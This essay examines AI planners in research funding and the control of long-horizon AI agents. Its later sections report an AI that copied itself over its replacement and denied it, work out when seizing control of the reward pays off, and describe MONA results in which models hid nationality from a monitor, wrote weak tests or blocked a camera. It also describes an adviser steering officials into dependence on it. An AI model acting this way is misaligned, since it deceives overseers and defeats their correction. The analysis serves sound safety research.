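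After any number of new grants, every possible split between the two fields is equally likely, so in the long run a field's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is therefore a 20 per cent chance that one field ends up with a tenth of the money or less, even though neither was better than the other. The shares also hardly move after a few hundred grants, so an official who looked at them then might think that someone had deliberately chosen a split that arose by chance.

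New fields are most at risk. If each field started with ten grants instead of one, the standard deviation of the final share would be 11 percentage points instead of 29.

The urn model exaggerates the problem, because a real funder looks at results as well as past shares. But an AI planner could reproduce the same effect by counting each field's total results. If two fields are equally good and one has four times the money, the richer field will produce up to four times as many results, so the planner will give it more. Counting results per pound would remove most of this bias. Estimating what the next pound would achieve would be better still, since that pound would usually achieve more in the field with less money.

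### What human panels already do

In sociology, the Matthew effect is the tendency of past success to bring further success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, measured it in a Dutch grant scheme for recent PhD graduates. They compared applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, so luck largely decided who won.

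| | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, excluding the first grant of €250,000. The winners' publications and citations showed no corresponding jump. Bol and colleagues conclude that having won a grant was itself an advantage in later competitions, although the money may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

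Some of the gap arose because narrow losers stopped applying. If they had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own usual rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant, which would have closed a little under a third of the gap.

The Dutch result may be unusually large. In other countries, the advantage for narrow winners often seems smaller and seems to come mainly from applying again more often. A first grant can also lead to better research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British medical researchers who won an early grant later attracted more research income, but their academic output did not otherwise differ overall. However, the women who won became more widely cited than the women who didn't.

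Whole universities show a similar pattern. Most of the universities that won extra funding in the competitions held by Germany's Excellence Initiative already had leading or average positions in research. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* cites studies in which few universities moved up or down the rankings afterwards, and others that contradicted earlier warnings about grants becoming more concentrated. Human decisions therefore seem to preserve existing differences without always widening them. Some of those differences are deserved, since some researchers are better than others, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* acknowledges.

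An AI system trained on records like the Dutch ones would correctly learn that a past grant predicts future success. A funder can delete past grants from the system's input, but not from a human reviewer's memory. This would help only partly, because publications, equipment and well-known collaborators reveal much of the same information.

AI could also make panels worse. Trattner and LaRosa point out that panels faced with equally polished applications may rely more on track records and preliminary data, which often depend on earlier funding. They propose small preparation grants for researchers who have worthwhile questions but lack the data or partners for a competitive application. A funder could test these grants within a few years by awarding them at random among suitable applicants and comparing how many in each group later win ordinary funding.

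### Leaving part of the budget to chance

Some funders, including the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use lotteries to choose between applications that reviewers rate about equally. Both schemes began this decade, so it is too early to tell whether lotteries lead to better research in the long run. The Dutch study offers indirect support. Applicants who narrowly won didn't go on to produce measurably better work than those who narrowly lost, so choosing between them by lot would apparently have made little difference to the quality of the research.

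*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) gives two arguments for using chance when an algorithm distributes a scarce resource. The first is that a lottery gives everyone with a claim some chance of getting it. The second is that if several decision-makers always choose the same candidates, they never learn about the others.

In the urn model, the more grants a funder awards by lottery, the more it corrects an imbalance between fields. Suppose one of two equally good fields has won eight of the first ten grants. If the funder keeps allocating grants according to past shares, that field's expected share stays at 80 per cent. If the funder instead awards a tenth of all grants by tossing a coin between the fields, the expected share is still 69 per cent after 1,000 grants. With half awarded by coin toss, it falls to 53 per cent.

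A small lottery would therefore do little to rebalance fields, and even these figures assume that each field has an equal chance. Funders usually draw lots among applications, so if the richer field submits 80 per cent of them, it will win about 80 per cent of the lottery money too.

The better reason for a lottery is the information it produces. If a funder supports a random sample of the projects its AI system would have rejected, the funder can eventually see what the system misses. Suppose the system's chosen projects produce 20 per cent more benefit on average than projects drawn at random. Giving a tenth of the money to random projects would then reduce the total benefit by less than 2 per cent. But the funder would need hundreds of random projects to detect a modest difference, and would have to judge them by early signals for many years.

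A funder could learn sooner whether losing a lottery discourages applicants less than an ordinary rejection does. An applicant who loses a draw has no reason to think the reviewers considered the project worse than those that won, so more of the losers may apply again. Funders can count those applications within two or three years.

### When several funders use the same model

Applicants rejected by one funder can often try another, which gives good ideas a second chance if the funders judge differently. That chance could disappear if the funders used the same AI. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm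 even though both would do better if neither used it.

The same can happen with research funders. Suppose one project among hundreds will lead to a breakthrough, and two funders can each support one project. Each funder's own panel has a 50 per cent chance of ranking that project first, and an AI system has a 70 per cent chance. If the AI system doesn't rank the project first, it places it far down the list. The funders choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked project left on its list. The table shows the chance that a given funder supports the breakthrough.

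| | Other funder uses its panel | Other funder uses the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| This funder uses its panel | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This funder uses the AI system | 52.5% | 35% |

Each funder does better with the AI system, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the chance that at least one of them supports the breakthrough is 70 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if both use panels, because funders using the same ranking make the same mistakes, while separate panels can make different ones. The chance is highest, at 85 per cent, when one funder uses a panel and the other uses AI. Competing firms might struggle to agree on that, but a government that controls both funders could arrange it.

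The loss from sharing a model is small in this example, and it may often be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind.

Buying models from different companies is only a partial remedy, because those models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.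 Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, but if the pattern has continued, better models may offer funders less variety.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs for a simulated job market. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the 20 rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. The firms hired the best people when they used the most accurate recent models, even though those models made similar mistakes, so a funder shouldn't choose a poor model merely because it differs from the others.

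A vote among several models can also fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but a correct answer lost whenever most of the models agreed on a wrong one.

Research funders can let different models or panels each control part of the budget instead of having them vote. A breakthrough is valuable even if only one of them supported it, so the funder doesn't have to know in advance which one is right. The funder could run the models on old applications to check whether they choose noticeably different projects. If they all choose the same ones, dividing the budget achieves nothing.

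Human reviewers also follow fashions and share blind spots, but they often disagree, as the Croatian scores showed. This disagreement is unfair to some applicants, but it has some value for a country because it lowers the chance that every funder will reject the same good idea.

### What a later correction costs

A funder can't always reopen a laboratory by changing a ranking the following year, because by then researchers may have found other jobs, students may have chosen other subjects and equipment may have been scrapped. A cut that saved little money can therefore become very expensive to reverse, a problem known as lock-in.

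Suppose a funder can keep a laboratory's small team and equipment going for £2 million a year. Over ten years this costs about £17 million in present value at a 3 per cent discount rate. If the funder closes the laboratory and then needs it in year ten, rebuilding it will cost £60 million and delay £200 million of benefits by eight years. Together these cost about £76 million in present value. Keeping the laboratory open is therefore worthwhile if the chance of needing it in year ten is above roughly 22 per cent.

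An AI planner that compared only this year's costs and expected results might close a laboratory in a declining field. If that was a mistake, the planner would get no further evidence of it, because a closed laboratory produces no results. Any later model would learn about the field from its final years, when funding was short and the best people were leaving. Human funders make this mistake too, but some of them will remember what the field could do before the cuts. A planner could avoid the mistake by valuing the option to expand the field later, but keeping a small team in every declining field would soon become expensive.

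A limit on how fast budgets can change would give people more time to notice a mistake. If no field could lose more than 5 per cent of its money a year, a field would take more than 13 years to lose half, which is long enough for three four-year reviews. With a limit of 10 per cent, it could lose half in less than seven years, with time for only one review. Such a limit wouldn't prevent a long decline, since a field that lost 5 per cent every year would have about a fifth of its money left after 30 years. It also wouldn't protect individual laboratories, because a 5 per cent cut to physics could close one laboratory and leave the others untouched.

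The limit would also block good changes, such as a rapid move into vaccine research during a pandemic. Officials could look through their past budgets for changes that would have broken the proposed limit, and count how many they are now glad of. If there were many, a limit on closures might work better than a limit on spending.

### When officials stop checking

Most funders promise that a person will check what an AI system recommends. Automation bias weakens these checks over time, because people who rarely find an error tend to look less carefully.

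Even if an AI system improves, more of its errors can get through if officials grow used to approving its output. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a year, 50 of them wrong, and alert officials catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 get through. A better system then makes only 20 errors a year, but the officials have become less alert and catch only 20 per cent of them, so 16 get through.

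The two people who checked the "la Caixa" Foundation's algorithms often overruled them, but they had a short list to read and could judge each application for themselves. An official who has to approve a 30-year budget for 20 fields has much less basis for an independent judgment.

A funder can measure how well its officials check the AI's recommendations. It could mix some deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones, count how many the officials catch, and remove the rest before they take effect. If the officials catch fewer each year, the funder knows that its human check is failing.

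Checking also depends on skills that people can lose. An official who has divided a physics budget herself can tell when a proposed division looks odd, but one who has only approved an AI system's budgets may not be able to. The funder is still responsible for the decision, as the American court's ruling on the humanities grants showed, but its staff may be unable to explain it.

### Gradual disempowerment

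*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs educated workers who pay taxes, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and trained. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper compares this to states that get their revenue from oil and so depend less on their citizens.

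Kulveit and colleagues argue that organisations stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, and that the resulting shortage of skilled people then makes AI more necessary. This part of their argument applies directly to research funding, where a funder might stop training staff to judge whole fields several years before any AI system could do the job well. Their wider argument implies that a government might spend less on training scientists if AI produced most of the discoveries and most of the tax revenue. They also suggest that the process could end in human extinction, but that conclusion needs many more steps, and nothing that has happened in research funding supports or refutes it.

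Philosophers and social scientists have objected that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like this one treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. These accounts leave out protest, political conflict and changes of mind, which have often altered how societies used earlier technologies.

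The recent cases partly support Jedlička. Within ten days of the first press report, CRANE promised to reassess the proposals its AI tool had rejected, and American scholars went to court and won. But these applicants and scholars knew they had lost something, and when. If an AI planner moved half a per cent of the budget from one field to another every year, nobody would receive a rejection letter. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that will shape the future of AI, and opposition that starts after laboratories have closed may come too late.

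Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI may do alone. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more useful AI becomes, the more organisations will want to get around them. UKRI's aim of halving grant processing time is an example of this kind of pressure.

### Limits on delegated authority

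A funder could let an AI system divide part of the budget for four years, after which its authority would end unless senior officials renewed it. But renewal becomes a formality once nobody can run a funding round without the system. To prevent this, officials could divide a tenth of the budget in every round before seeing the system's recommendations. This would take extra staff time, but it would keep the officials in practice and show where they and the system disagree.

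A funder could also extend the system's authority in stages. The system might first give advice, then rank applications, and later make small grants within a fixed spending cap. Each stage needs a test that produces results quickly, such as counting the good applications the system rejects or checking whether it stays within its instructions. Ten good years of making £50,000 grants would still be a poor reason to let the system allocate billions, though it might persuade an impatient government. A spending cap is more dependable than the tests because it limits the damage even if they have missed a problem.

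Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. In the Netherlands, many people who narrowly missed a grant didn't apply for the next one, and people who are that easily discouraged probably won't appeal either. Those who do appeal are likely to be more confident and to have universities that can help them, so relying on appeals could add to the Matthew effect.

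A funder would learn more by having a panel review a random sample of the AI system's rejections. If the panel read 100 out of 1,000 rejected applications and would have funded eight, the funder could estimate that the system had wrongly rejected about 80, with a plausible range of about 35 to 150. That estimate treats the panel's judgement as correct, which it may not be, but it doesn't depend on which applicants chose to complain.

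Neither appeals nor samples of rejected applications would help a whole field that was slowly losing money. To help such a field, a funder could publish each field's share of funding every year and let bodies such as the Institute of Physics formally challenge changes. These bodies would argue for their own members' interests, so the funder would still need someone who understood the fields well enough to decide between them without asking the AI system.

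## Does planning far ahead make AI harder to control?

An AI system that pursues a goal thirty years away may be more likely to reach it if nobody can switch the system off or change its instructions in the meantime. Some researchers think this makes very capable long-term planners too dangerous to build. Others reply that AI has little advantage at planning decades ahead, or that people can get long-term plans from systems whose training rewards only near-term results.

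### The case for a ban

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that an agent trained to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from control if they might one day withhold that reward. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen defines these as algorithms designed to choose whichever plan they expect to do most for a given goal over a long period. He also sets out the assumptions behind the argument:

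1. The agent can work out how the world works at least as well as people can.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by interfering with whatever delivers the reward. An agent that officials score on its budgets, for example, might consider altering the stored scores.
4. Trying this out isn't very costly.
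5. Some course of action open to the agent would probably succeed in taking control away from people.

Cohen concludes that such an agent would probably take control, set its reward to the maximum and then protect that arrangement from interruption. Since the chance of interruption never falls to zero, the agent could always gain a little by using more resources to reduce it. He thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

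The argument depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how likely an attempt to seize control is to succeed. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 points a year for working as instructed, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that officials permanently replace it. It could instead spend a year earning nothing while it tries to seize control of the scoring. If it succeeds, it gets 1 point every year from then on, and if it fails, it gets nothing. With a yearly discount factor of γ, working as instructed is worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.95γ). An attempt with a chance p of success is worth pγ ÷ (1 − γ).

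| γ | Value of working as instructed | Value of an attempt certain to succeed | Chance of success needed for an attempt to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Never pays |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 46% |
| 0.97 | 7.6 | 32.3 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 99.0 | 10% |

A more patient agent would therefore accept worse odds. Better security would lower the agent's chance of success, and greater capability would raise it. The example assumes the agent values only points, which may not be true of real systems. Losing control also does not require a long horizon, because AI agents took unauthorised actions during short tasks in 2026.

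Such an agent is difficult to test. Giving it a real chance to escape would be reckless, but a capable agent might recognise a fake chance and behave well until its release. Cohen expects tests with fake chances to work for years on weaker agents and then fail on the first agent that recognises the test.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggests that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate how much computing power it would take to train one with those abilities. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe. He accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems.

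Even a simple program fits Cohen's definition if it picks the research budget with the highest expected benefit by 2056. A spreadsheet that did this would stay legal because it can't escape human control, but a leading language model that a funder had trained to maximise benefits over thirty years might become illegal.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Cohen's argument is about agents that maximise reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about which actions are best for most possible goals.

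Suppose a planner can accept being shut down, which is permanent, or keep running for ten years and then choose one of nine other permanent outcomes. Nobody has told us its goal, so we give each outcome, and each of the ten years before it, a random reward between 0 and 1. The chance that staying on is the better choice is then

½ + 0.4γ¹⁰

| γ | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
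| 0.9 | 64% |
| 0.97 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 86% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% |

When γ is 0, only the next year counts, so the planner is equally likely to choose either option. As γ approaches 1, the ten years of waiting stop mattering and the planner compares only the permanent outcomes. Shutdown is the best of these ten outcomes only one time in ten.

Turner and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the rewards being random. If a goal makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another outcome creates a goal that makes it better to stay on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and nine if there are nine other outcomes. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, most scoring rules make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't reach any other outcome.

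"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average value an agent can achieve from a given situation across many goals. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2 and a free choice between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3. Seeking power in this sense isn't always best. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is the right choice for only a third of random goals, because the route to the extra options is a detour.

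### Do trained systems behave like optimal ones?

The theorems assume a finite number of situations and an agent that always knows which one it is in and follows the best possible policy for its goal. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and could try to reward the agent for accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies slightly worse than optimal.

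Today's language models may be much further from optimal than that, at least when planning over decades, because their training on short tasks has not selected for the best thirty-year policy.

Barak and Edelman give an example of this gap in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one word at a time. If it had been maximising its total score over a long text it was writing, it could have started by repeating a nonsense word. The first few repetitions would have scored badly, but every later one would have been easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

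A system can also resist shutdown even if it is far from optimal. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal for a ban, describes one such case in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). In an experiment by the research group Apollo, an AI system read in its files that a new version was going to replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, did so, and then told the person in charge that it didn't know what had happened. The experiment was controlled, so nothing escaped, and one case is weak evidence of how often a system would do this.

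Bengio suggests that this behaviour may come partly from imitating human writing, since people usually try to stay alive. If he is right, Cohen's exemption for systems that imitate people looks less safe. Cohen answers that an imitator would pursue a goal no more competently than the person it imitates, so people could deal with it as they deal with each other. This is more reassuring for a single copy working at human speed than for thousands of copies working together.

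### Does AI have an advantage at long-term strategy?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. They doubt that it will gain as much from planning years ahead, because the real world becomes unpredictable. A good weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods until neither beats the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics.

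Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to long-term leadership, citing test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If speed were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose leaders for their contacts and confidence, and the scores cover only the human range.

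Barak and Edelman's more important point is that a long-term AI planner would compete against people who had their own AI engineers, analysts and security tools, none of which would need long-term goals. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI staff, and another run entirely by AI. They don't think the second company would have an overwhelming advantage.

Forecasting research partly supports Barak and Edelman, since specialist knowledge helped with 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. But an agent could benefit from being in control in 2056 without being able to predict what 2056 will be like. Uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, which is why a funder pays to keep a real option open. The planner in the shutdown example doesn't need to know today which of the nine outcomes will be best, as long as it can find out before choosing. It might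 also secure its position through hacking, a short-term skill at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They reply that defenders will have AI too and could use it to build much more secure software. Their case therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, which long-term unpredictability doesn't guarantee.

If AI is best at work that people can check when it is finished, a research funder can use AI to gather evidence and estimate costs, and lose little by deciding for itself how to divide the money.

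### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Cohen and colleagues would judge which long-term planners are too dangerous by the resources used to train them. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami argues that this misses much of what matters, because modern agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while running. Regulators would also struggle to measure that computation, because agents can store results, reuse them later and share them with each other.

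He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take in a row on its own, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator could allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 carried very low risk.

This rule doesn't require anyone to predict how a catastrophe would happen or to observe the whole state of the world. Its weakness is that most longer sequences will be untested, because an agent with 100 possible actions has 100 times as many sequences of eleven actions as of ten. Osogami also acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

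In research funding, the number of actions an AI planner takes is a poor measure of its influence. It could shape thirty years of research in about eight actions, far fewer than a coding agent may take in a day. Under Osogami's rule, a person would review each budget before the planner continued. This is sensible, but it protects the funder only if the reviewer can tell a good budget from a bad one.

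### Is an adviser safer?

A planner that only gives advice may still have a reason to seek control. Even though people make every decision, its advice can change how much they rely on it.

Suppose an AI adviser earns a point each time officials accept its proposed budget, and they accept 60 per cent of its proposals. It could propose closing the funder's analysis team to save money, but this is unpopular and lowers the chance that officials accept that budget to 50 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that officials then find it so hard to check the adviser's work that they accept 90 per cent of its later proposals. Over eight budgets, proposing the closure would earn the adviser an expected 6.8 points, compared with 4.8 for leaving the team alone. If each budget were scored separately, proposing the closure would only lower the adviser's expected score.

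The adviser cannot spend money in either case. Its incentive comes from adding up its scores over several budgets, and this would speed up the loss of human judgement that automation already tends to cause.

An experiment with simulated loans shows that a system can misuse advice even when someone else decides. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality. In the main version, the model then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a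 second AI system checking for mentions of nationality didn't notice.

In another version, the trained model only gave advice, and a separate model that the researchers never retrained made the decisions. The researchers scored the adviser's summaries by how well those decisions turned out, and it again learned to pass on nationality through tone. If a funder scored an AI adviser on the results of its advice, the adviser could learn to steer officials in the same way. Advice is safer than direct control because officials can refuse it, but the incentive to steer them remains unless the adviser's score is independent of what people later do with the advice.

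### Rewarding approval instead of results

Cohen has designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and receives its final reward before the door opens and its actions can affect the outside world. The agent may understand how its advice will change the world, but those changes can't affect its reward. Cohen admits that businesses would find this inconvenient, because the agent can't deal with the economy continuously. It would be much less inconvenient for a funder that sets a budget every four years.

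Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), applies a similar idea to training. Instead of counting all later rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, MONA judges each action only by

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate, before the results are known, of how useful an action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to take actions with distant benefits, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a poor plan look good.

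They compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality. In a programming task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that even a poor program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

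The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but planning too far ahead made it more likely to cheat.

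These experiments are small. The two that used language models had only two steps each, and the third, which had more steps, used a toy world. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just stores the expected test answers. It reduces the reward for long-term scheming, but a model may still have learned to scheme elsewhere.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They don't recommend MONA for most current systems, because developers can still catch and correct most cheating. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures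 would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitoring to find them. A research plan whose failures may stay hidden for decades nearly fits that exception.

### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Bengio proposes building AI that has no goals. His "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses about the world, give each a probability, and use them to answer questions. He compares current language models to actors, who learn to imitate people and then to please them. He wants to train something more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people behave as they do.

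Scientist AI would treat human statements differently from current models. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", a current model learns that people say this in interviews. Scientist AI would record only that the applicant said it, then assess whether the applicant agreed or just wanted the job. A funder could treat a grant applicant's promise of a cure within ten years the same way.

For safety, Bengio mainly proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance were low enough. He argues that this takes only prediction, so the guardrail needs no goals of its own. But he presented this as a research plan and said it isn't obvious that anyone can build such a system. Its predictions could also help people who want to cause harm.

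### Can these designs serve a thirty-year plan?

MONA suits research funding better than it suits Go. A Go program is much weaker if it can't learn from wins and losses, but a funder's agent wouldn't get its final results until the 2050s anyway. The funder already has to rely on people's judgement of what research will be worth, and MONA would make that judgement the agent's reward.

The agent would then plan about as well as the people approving its work. If they undervalued slow, unfashionable research, so would the agent. Silver and Sutton raise this objection to training on experts' opinions. Getting enough approvals would also be slow, because a panel that spent a full working day on each draft budget would judge only about 250 a year. A funder would probably have to train a second model to predict the panel's opinions, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

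The funder would also want its approvers to learn from experience. They could study programmes that began before the agent was involved, such as the aneurysm research, and use what they learned to judge the agent's new proposals. But scoring the agent on what happened after its own earlier budgets would bring back the problem in the loan experiment.

A working Scientist AI could answer the conditional questions that a plan depends on, such as how many physicists would leave after a 10 per cent cut in grants. Officials could draft five budgets, ask for the likely effects of each and choose one. The AI would have no more evidence about the 2050s than other systems, so its honest answers might often be very uncertain.

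The safety of this arrangement depends on people choosing the budget. If a funder connected the system to a program that searched millions of budgets for the one with the highest predicted benefit, the combination would fit Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent, even though the system itself had no goals. The search might also pick a budget that gave the system more influence, simply because that budget had the highest predicted benefit.

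An AI agent can help with a thirty-year plan without being rewarded for results over thirty years. The funder could keep the plan's goals, promises and triggers in its own written record and run a separate session of the agent for each budget. Each session's score would depend only on what officials thought of its proposal. The agent would then have no reason to build up influence for the next session, but officials would have to notice for themselves when the plan was going wrong.
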